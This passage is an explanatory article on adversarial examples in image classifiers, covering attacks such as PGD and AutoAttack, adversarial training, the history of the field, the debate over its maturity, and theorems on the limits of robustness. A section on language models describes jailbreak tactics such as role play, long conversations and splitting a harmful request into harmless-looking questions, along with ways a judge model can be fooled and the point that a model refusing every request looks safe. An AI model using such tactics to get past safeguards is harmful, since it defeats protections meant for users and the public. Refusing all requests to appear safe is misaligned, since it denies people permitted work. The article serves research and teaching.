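# Adversarial Examples in Image Recognition: Why the Field Is Still Young and How Machine Vision Differs from Human Vision

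## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, usually while people still see the original content. In image recognition, the alteration is often a faint pattern across the whole picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They slightly altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, had labelled correctly. The altered versions were hard to tell from the originals, but AlexNet labelled every one shown in the paper "ostrich".

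Researchers study both attacks, which find such alterations, and defences, which make models better able to withstand them. A model is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under attack. Defences have improved a good deal, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

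### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a vector of 3,072 numbers. Images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, are usually 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Researchers normally scale the values to lie between 0 and 1. Since most image files store each colour value in 8 bits, the smallest step on that scale is 1/255.

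A classifier is a function that takes such a vector, x, and returns one score, or logit, per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is for an image whose correct label is y. The most common choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

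The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. In training, a computer repeatedly calculates the gradient with respect to the model's internal parameters, or weights, and changes them slightly to lower the loss. The same calculation can give the gradient with respect to the pixel values. Most attacks keep the weights fixed and change the pixels to raise the loss.

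### The definition, and how large a change may be

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition in the form that most current work uses. Let x be an image that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. Another image z is an adversarial example for x if

- the class with the highest score for z is not c,
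- the distance between x and z is at most ε, and
- z is itself a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produced it, which gives a distance for each image. With a fixed budget, the result for each image is a yes or a no, which is easier to turn into a percentage over a test set.

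*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), describes the three usual measures of distance between an original image and its altered version. The L0 norm counts how many values have changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so it stays small when many values each change slightly. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change.

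*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the field's main public leaderboard, set the budgets that most papers now report. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class relative CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking uses an L2 budget of 0.5. These settings are still in use, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models across the four rankings, 98 of them in the CIFAR-10 L∞ ranking. A budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image change at once by up to about 3% of the full range. If they all change by that much, the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget, which fits Bunzel's description of the L2 setting as the weaker threat.

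These budgets are based on the assumption that no change within them alters what a person would say the picture shows. The assumption fails when ε is large enough. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may move each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. At 8/255 the assumption mostly holds, although *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a small human study that roughly a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label.

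A norm and a budget are part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Some attackers want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack), and others want a particular one (a targeted attack). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They concede that small-norm changes are a poor match for real threats, but argue that they are still worth studying because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Robustness to small-norm changes does not imply robustness under those conditions.

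### The one-step attack and projected gradient descent

The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the model's weights, and ∇ₓ L the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and works backwards to get the slope of the loss for each pixel value. The attacker then uses only the sign of each slope, adding ε to the value where the slope is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. An L∞ budget lets each value change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, so if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, changing every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss would be the best possible attack.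 On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

The loss of a deep network bends, however, and the slope at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss at the far edge of the budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that the one-step method was built for speed and not to find the best attack. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

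xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which resets any value that exceeds the budget to its limit. Bartoldson and colleagues, for instance, use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The attack starts at a random point inside the allowed region. A value that moves in the same direction at every step soon reaches its limit and stays there, while others reverse direction as the gradient changes.

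To test whether a better search could find much worse images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The conjecture has held up well for networks like theirs but badly for some others.

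### A linear example

A linear classifier shows how changing each pixel value by 3% can change the predicted label. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adds the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the change per value, ε, be 8/255, or about 0.0314.

To lower the score, an attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative weight. Each change then lowers the score, and the total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.0314 × 30.72, or about 0.96.

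If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, the 3,072 contributions keep the same size but mostly cancel. The typical shift (its standard deviation) is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The worst-case change therefore shifts the score √3,072, or about 55, times as much as a typical random change of the same size. For an image with a score of +0.5, the attacker's change is more than enough to turn "cat" into "dog", while random signs would have to produce a shift nearly 29 times their typical size.

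The gap between the worst-case and random shifts widens with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues put the worst-case shift at εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. It therefore grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only with √n. For a 150,528-value ImageNet picture and weights of equal size, the ratio is about 388. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the general relation for linear classifiers. With high probability, and up to constant factors, random noise must be √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change before it alters the answer, where d is the number of dimensions. They extended the result to classifiers with curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough. In their analysis, an attacker who can alter only a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a change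 only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the same contrast in experiments on digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. That deep networks behave like the linear model is one of several competing explanations for why they fail.

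### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence trains the model on attacked images that carry their original labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, such as all those with an L∞ norm of at most 8/255, and E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ is the average over images and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss on an image as large as possible. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, a computer runs PGD on each batch of training images, uses the gradient of the loss on the attacked images to update the weights, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights.

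The inner problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier. The attacker can always reduce the correct side's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.96 in the example above, so training has to widen the margin or shrink the weights. No such formula exists for a deep network, and PGD only approximates the maximum. The quality of the approximation matters. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples at large budgets adapted to those particular images and had no resistance to PGD. Network size mattered too, as small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same class for every image. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation.

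If the loss stayed small for every image under every change within the budget, no attack within that budget could succeed. A low loss under PGD does not establish this, because PGD may not have found the change that causes the highest loss.

### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. One adversarial example proves that the model fails on an image, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust on it, since a better attack might succeed. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, which means that no efficient general method is known. Certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change within a given radius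 alters the model's answer, give a lower bound.

One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained shows how much the choice of attack matters. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same weights, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

Longer searches do not always help. Croce and Hein traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a thousand changes none of its answers, but it moves the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Against one published defence, an improved PGD left a robust accuracy of 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss, but zero when it used a different loss and aimed at particular wrong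 classes.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with the "difference of logits ratio" loss, which divides the gap between the correct class and a wrong one by another gap between scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
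- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses only the model's scores. It can succeed where gradients are useless.

The three gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations each. Each later attack runs only on images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust if it survives all four. Croce and Hein applied the set to 49 published models, leaving out defences with random components, and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model.

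AutoAttack is still the usual test; *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the reference benchmark. But Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. On one model it measured 18.50% robust accuracy, which the RobustBench team lowered to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times. They chose this attack because it had been more effective than the gradient-based attacks on that model, a common sign of a problem with the gradients. A test designed around the weaknesses of a particular defence, like this one, is called an adaptive attack.

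Small differences in procedure also matter when two models have similar scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's, using a lighter version of the test with 40 steps and without FAB. Bartoldson and colleagues put the difference at about one point for a 40-step PGD test.

### What the attacker knows

All of these scores assume a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has less access to the model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, distinguish black-box attacks that use the model's output scores, attacks that use only its final label, and transfer attacks, which do not query the model. A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and relies on their tendency to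 mislead other models too.

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool others, but the success rate varies widely. Wang and colleagues attacked a standard network, ResNet-50, on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 figure. A ten-step version of the gradient-sign attack succeeded on 99.6% of images against ResNet-50 itself. The same images caused errors 36.5% of the time in VGG-16, a network of a related type, and 7.5% of the time in a vision transformer, which has a different design. The one-step attack succeeded much less often against ResNet-50 (49.2%) but more often against VGG-16 (54.6%), apparently because the ten-step attack fits its changes too closely to the network it targets. Some methods designed for transfer do far better, with one reaching 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the transformer.

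Adversarial training makes transferred attacks less effective. The network that Mądry and colleagues tested kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack, 64.2% when the adversarial images were made using an independently trained copy of the network, and about 86% when they were made using a copy trained only on ordinary pictures. A defence that looks strong against transferred images may therefore be weak against an attacker with full access. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with full access, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works.

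### Three reasons to study the problem

Carlini and colleagues distinguish three motives for this research, and how much a result matters can depend heavily on the motive.

In security, the attackers are people who gain from a model's mistakes, such as someone trying to get a forbidden image past a content filter. The threat depends on how much access they have, how much money or effort an attack takes, and what they stand to gain. They may not need to keep the change to the image small. Carlini and colleagues remark that the often-cited example of altered road signs may have limited practical importance, since few attackers would profit from harming self-driving cars.

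Adversarial testing can help assess a system's general reliability even when no attacker is expected. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of testing a self-driving car against worst-case inputs. Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A determined search that finds nothing is much better evidence that the system is reliable. A search that finds a failure is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how often that failure would occur by chance. In the linear example, a random change had 55 times less effect than a deliberately chosen one.

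The remaining reason to study adversarial examples is to understand how machines see. On many image tests, networks are nearly as accurate as people, yet changes that people barely notice can reduce the networks' accuracy to the level of guessing. To Carlini and colleagues, this suggests that networks and people reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways. Research for this purpose requires a small budget, but the attack doesn't have to be one that anyone would carry out. A filter that rejected every altered image might satisfy a security engineer, but it would not reduce the difference between human and machine vision.

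## How old the field is and why researchers call it immature

Researchers have studied ways to fool learned classifiers since at least 2004, and deep image networks since 2013. Those who still call the field young or immature usually mean that it lacks things other branches of computer security have, such as settled definitions and lasting defences.

### The dispute over the start date

Many papers begin the history with Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in December 2013 and at a conference in 2014. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception in *Wild Patterns* (2018) and trace the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on spam filters. Lowd and Meek studied the same problem in 2005. The filters were linear classifiers with a weight for each word in a message. Spammers misspelled words that counted against them and added words typical of legitimate mail.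 A few well-chosen changes could get a message past the filter without making it much harder to read.

In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached images, where text filters could not find it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images. To defeat this software, spammers covered the images with noise patterns like those in CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. These images come close to the modern definition of an adversarial example, but their noise was random and easy to see. Szegedy and colleagues instead calculated faint changes for a particular network.

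Academic work grew alongside the spam. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues questioned whether machine learning was suitable where attackers are present, and they distinguished attacks on the training data from attacks on the finished model. NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007. In September 2013, three months before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues appeared, Biggio and seven colleagues presented a paper that used gradients to mislead classifiers of handwritten digits and PDF files. Carlini (2018), a security researcher known for breaking published defences, puts Biggio's paper first in a reading list for newcomers.

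Biggio and Roli co-wrote the September paper, so they have a stake in this dispute, but the dates support them. They also object that researchers working on deep networks rediscovered known results. One was that attacks transfer from one model to another, which people had tested on older kinds of classifier before deep networks. But Szegedy and colleagues did find something new, because the experience with spam had given little reason to expect that barely visible changes would fool a classifier.

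The wider field is therefore about 22 years old, and the study of adversarial examples in deep image networks is about 13. AlexNet dates from 2012, so researchers have known about adversarial examples in deep networks for almost as long as these networks have been the leading method in image recognition.

### What the paper counts measure

Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples posted to arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers share their work. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2019) put the total at over 1,000 in August 2019, with more than one new paper a day. The list stopped updating in September 2025, at 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced that a research group there would continue it. Waseda University (2026) lists 2,806 further papers up to 1 September 2026, or about eight a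 day, bringing the combined total to about 16,500.

These numbers depend heavily on how people count. In *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018), David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, used Google Scholar to project about 1,240 papers on adversarial examples for 2018 alone. That is more than the round figure Carlini gave a year later for all years combined. The Waseda group uses a classifier trained on Carlini's list and keeps every paper that scores 40% or more. In a test, the classifier almost always ranked a paper on Carlini's list above one that was not, but the group's list still covers far more than image recognition. Its ten highest-scoring papers for August 2026 include work on traffic signs, aerial photographs, malware and network intrusion. Lower-scoring papers cover chatbots, robots and poisoned documents.

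The number of papers reflects effort more than progress, because a defence and the attack that breaks it each add one to the total. At an AI safety workshop in 2024, Carlini said that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere". In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to researchers who work on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, he offered the field's history as a "cautionary tale". The remark about getting nowhere exaggerates his own view, since in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022) he answered "Obviously not" when he asked whether the field had made zero progress.

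### The comparison with cryptography

In 2018, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot wrote that the study of adversarial examples was "in its infancy", and Evans called it "a new and immature research area". Evans added, however, that information security had dealt with the general problem for thousands of years, and gave the example of the Trojan horse, which the Trojans classified as a gift. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini described the field before 2018 as "rather immature" and declined to complain about the defences of that time.

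Evans and Carlini measure the field against cryptography, which has precise definitions of security and proofs that use them. Evans compared the attacker success rates that researchers in different branches of security tolerate. Carlini (2021) used these figures in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* and credited Evans. The last column comes from Evans's talk.

| Field | Attacker's success rate against a good defence | Rate at which the defence counts as broken | Proofs of security |
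|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ (1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸) | 2⁻¹²⁷ | Required |
| Systems security | 2⁻³² (about 1 in 4.3 billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in a million) | Common |
| Adversarial machine learning | 2⁻¹ (1 in 2) | 2⁰ (every time) | "Making progress?" |

The rates do not all measure the same thing. In cryptography, the rate is the chance that an attacker with limited computing power defeats a system whose key is secret and random. In image recognition, it is the share of test images on which an attack works, and the attacker usually knows everything about the model. Even so, cryptographers apply a stricter standard. They consider a cipher broken if an attack doubles a minute chance of success. In image recognition, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained was a landmark defence even though it misclassified more than half of its test images under the strongest attack they reported.

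Carlini (2019) also claimed that the field was at the stage of cryptography before Shannon. Claude Shannon gave a mathematical definition of perfect secrecy in the 1940s and proved what a cipher needs to achieve it. Before then, people designed ciphers that looked hard to break and waited to see whether anyone broke them. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, repeated Carlini's description and gave a later example of what the field lacks. In the 1980s, Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security, which requires that an attacker who intercepts an encrypted message has no advantage over one who does not. The definition covers every attack within the attacker's computing limits, including those nobody has invented yet.

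In a 2021 talk, Carlini considers a more hopeful comparison, to cryptography in the 1990s, shortly before it produced a cipher that has lasted. He rejects the comparison partly because of the success rates in the table. He also shows altered pictures that are all the same L2 distance from an original, apparently to illustrate that this distance is a poor measure of what people notice. He points out that networks have trouble with ordinary changes in the kind of photograph they receive, even when no one attacks them.

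Carlini is referring to the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher the US standards agency adopted in 2001 after a search that began in 1997. In his 2022 talk, he called AES "basically perfect" and complained that machine-learning researchers, after more than six years, were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

The comparison with AES is harsher than the comparison with Shannon's time, and the two are hard to reconcile. The designers of AES had half a century of theory to build on. If image recognition still lacks a foundation like Shannon's, nobody should expect the field to settle on a lasting defence in six years. Cipher designers also have an easier task in one respect, since they can choose whatever function is hardest to attack. An image classifier has to match people's judgments of what a picture shows, and no one can write down a function that specifies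 those judgments.

### Four signs of maturity

In talks, Evans warns against judging a field by how organised it looks. Alchemy had a clear, testable goal, an established theory and methodical laboratory work for most of a thousand years. It was wrong, although it led to modern chemistry. A mature field needs a problem that its members agree on, a theory that makes correct predictions, results that build on one another, and evaluations that people can trust.

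On the problem itself, researchers have agreed on a benchmark but not on whether it is the right one. Evans went through the papers at the 2018 workshop where he was speaking. Six defined an adversarial example by its small distance from an original. Three used what he calls an oracle definition, under which the input may change by any amount as long as what people care about stays the same. Evans has several objections to the distance definition:

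- Any model that divides its inputs into classes has some inputs close to a boundary, and so has adversarial examples.
- The limit on the attacker is unnatural.
- Every adversarial example counts equally, however much or little harm it would do.

The oracle definition works well for malicious software. Evans and his colleagues altered infected PDF files and opened them on a simulated computer to check that they still did harm. In image recognition, the oracle is human perception, which no program can replace. Evans remarked in 2019 that anyone who had a way to know the true label of every image would not need a classifier. A fixed limit on pixel changes avoids this problem and makes results comparable, but it excludes most of what a real attacker might do.

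Theory is further behind. A cryptographer can estimate how much more work each added key bit creates for someone attacking a standard cipher, but researchers cannot predict how robust an image network will be from its design and training data. They have to train the network and attack it. Many theorems about robustness concern idealised data, and researchers still disagree about why networks are vulnerable. The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues relate robust accuracy to model size, data and computation. These laws are useful for planning, but they describe a trend within adversarial training and do not explain the vulnerability.

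Results have accumulated in some parts of the field but not in others. Carlini (2019), in *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared the field with image generation, which had gone from crude pictures in 2014 to detailed ones in 2017. He called the progress from six years of work on adversarial examples less impressive. By 2022 the contrast was greater, as a generator could draw a corgi in sunglasses riding a bicycle through Times Square. The comparison is a little unfair, because an image generator can impress people with its typical output, while a classifier is not robust on an image if even one altered version fools it. But the comparison does fit the history of defences, many of which left later researchers nothing to build on once someone had broken them. Adversarial training is an exception, and researchers have been improving the same basic method since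 2017.

Evaluations have improved the most, though from a low starting point. Carlini and three colleagues examined thirteen recent defences in early 2020. For ten of them, the researchers who proposed the defence had at least tried an attack designed for it, whereas earlier researchers had often run only existing attacks. Carlini's group still broke all thirteen, mostly by exploiting known weaknesses, although he had expected the defences to have "undeniably" improved.

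Carlini partly blamed how the field reviews and rewards work. Each major machine-learning conference was receiving between 50 and 100 papers on defences, too many for the few reviewers who knew how to test them. A researcher who spends six months on a defence also has little reason to attack it seriously, because a broken defence is hard to publish. Reviewers also expected every defence to work under every threat model, which favoured ambitious papers that were wrong over modest ones that were correct. By 2022 he was more positive about evaluation methods, saying the field had become "really good at knowing how to evaluate correctly, if you try hard". AutoAttack, released in 2020, has also made a basic test much easier to run.

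### The move to language models

Many researchers have since turned from image classifiers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026) that this shift has made the field's difficulties worse. The 2025 version of the paper had a milder title, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

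Their argument starts from image recognition, where the attacker's goal was clear, the limit on changes to the image was simple, and accuracy on a test set measured success. They call this a "toy" problem, which researchers still failed to solve, and they claim that the problems researchers now study in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The difficulty of definition is clearest with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its safeguards should block. "Harmful" content has no formal definition, and people without expert knowledge may be unable to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may do. An image attack must be limited so that the picture still shows the original object, but a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, so any prompt is allowed. That includes asking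 the model to repeat a harmful text the attacker already has, which reveals no new weakness. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model, which would be a trivial attack on an image classifier because anyone can train one to give wrong answers.

Solutions are harder to find for language models partly because text is made of separate units. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but cannot change a word by a small amount in the same way. Automated attacks on image models have long outperformed people, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, using tricks such as role play and long conversations. The shortage of strong automated attacks also makes defense harder, because adversarial training needs a steady supply of them.

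Researchers often evaluate a defence by asking another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool it. A defence with a filter that resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss the same harmful answers as the judge. A model that refuses every request would also look very safe. Companies update their models without announcing it, so one group may be unable to reproduce what another found a few months earlier.

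Rando and colleagues review six areas of research, including jailbreaks and attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models. They list seven obstacles and find that attacks on training data face all of them. They advise demonstrating clear and immediate dangers even when nobody can measure them precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems, like that of small pixel changes in images. They think researchers who cannot make progress on these problems have little hope of solving broader ones.

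These researchers use image recognition both as their example of slow progress and as their model of how to choose a problem. Work on it continues, as the Waseda list for August 2026 includes new image attacks, new versions of adversarial training and clothing designed to hide people from detectors.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also warns that work on language models may repeat past mistakes, but its conclusion is more hopeful. It treats the new subject as a "fresh start" and proposes dividing it into smaller problems whose results researchers can measure, reproduce and compare.

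### The case that the field has matured

Rando and colleagues raise several objections to their own position. One is that problems look harder now because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security, which would make giving up the pixel budget a sign of maturity. The authors do not really rebut this objection. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

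Another objection is that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but see hardly any improvement against the strongest attacks. This reply is much weaker for image classifiers, because robust accuracy already measures the worst case, and the best CIFAR-10 scores have risen well above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported. The gains are limited to particular perturbation budgets, but within those budgets they hold against determined attackers. Researchers also now have a public leaderboard, a standard set of attacks, and robustness certificates for large photographs, none of which existed in 2013. Carlini named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that surprised him most.

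These complaints are not independent opinions. Carlini gave many of the talks that describe the field as immature and co-wrote the position paper, while Evans's 2019 lecture quotes Carlini and Carlini's talks quote Evans. Carlini also specialises in breaking defences, which gives him unusual expertise but may mean he sees the field's failures more often than its successes. His findings about individual defences are easy to check, because an attack either works or it doesn't, but a general verdict such as "got nowhere" depends much more on what one hoped for.

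By early 2024 Carlini's complaint had shifted from the quality of the research to its use. In *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, Carlini (2024) credited the field with "sophisticated attacks and compelling defenses" but said it had had little practical impact. Developers did not use adversarial training or randomised smoothing, a method that provides certificates, to protect the largest models of the time against adversarial examples.

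## Theorems on the limits and costs of robustness

So many defences have failed that some researchers have asked whether a robust classifier can exist. Experiments cannot settle this, because they test only the models that people have built. A theorem can cover every possible classifier, but it requires assumptions about the data, and nobody has a full mathematical description of natural images. The theorems therefore apply to image recognition only as far as images match their assumptions.

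### Why points in high dimensions lie close to a boundary

On a high-dimensional sphere, unlike on a globe, almost every point is close to the equator. The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in n dimensions a typical coordinate is about 1/√n. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image, that is 0.018. About 95% of the sphere lies within 0.036 of the equator, whichever direction counts as north, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

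If a classifier labels the northern half "cat" and the southern half "dog", nearly every cat is a short step from a dog. A differently shaped boundary does not help. The isoperimetric inequality, a classical result in geometry, implies that if a region covers at least half the sphere, the share of the sphere within distance ε of it is at least

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

In three dimensions, extending a half sphere by 0.1 increases its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. In 3,072 dimensions, the same extension leaves out fewer than one point in seven million. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

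Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used it to connect adversarial examples with ordinary mistakes. Their artificial dataset has two classes: points on a sphere of radius 1, and points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most about

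Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The bound holds wherever the mistakes are. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million increases the distance only to about 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. But a simpler network, whose design suited the task, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples on either sphere. Robustness is therefore possible on this dataset, but only for a classifier with almost no errors.

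Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every concentrated space, where most points lie close to any set that holds half the probability. They start from the region where the classifier is wrong. Expanding this region a short distance takes in half of all points, and expanding it again takes in almost all the rest. One such space consists of strings of n random bits, which the attacker may flip. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof that flipping on the order of √n bits can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. Unlike these bits, the pixels of a photograph are not independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images are concentrated.

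*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes limits that follow from a classifier's ordinary mistakes from limits that the geometry of the problem imposes on every classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound that does not depend on an error rate. They treat images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. For a random image of that class, the probability that the classifier is wrong, or that a change of Euclidean length ε makes it wrong, is at least

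1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread. If the class is spread evenly (U = 1), at least 99.97% of images are vulnerable to a change of length 1, which is small compared with the distance of 55 between opposite corners of a CIFAR-sized cube.

Photographs are far from evenly spread through the cube, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the formula gives no guarantee once U exceeds about 15, and U could be exponentially large for real images. If images lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little noise to every image would thicken the surface so that the theorem applies again, but the noise then counts as part of the change. At the L∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee for any U.

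Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a large number of pixels does not in itself make classifiers easier to fool. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of b × b identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b². It multiplies by b both the length of the image and the length of the change needed to fool every possible classifier. Adversarially trained networks for enlarged digits followed this rule. CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than networks for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, although the dimensions are nearly equal. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of images in each CIFAR class.

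A class of images could fill almost none of the cube and still be fragile. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns d random numbers into a picture. Smooth here means that moving the input by some distance moves the picture by at most L times that distance. If no class contains more than half the images, the share of images within distance η of a different answer is at least

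1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

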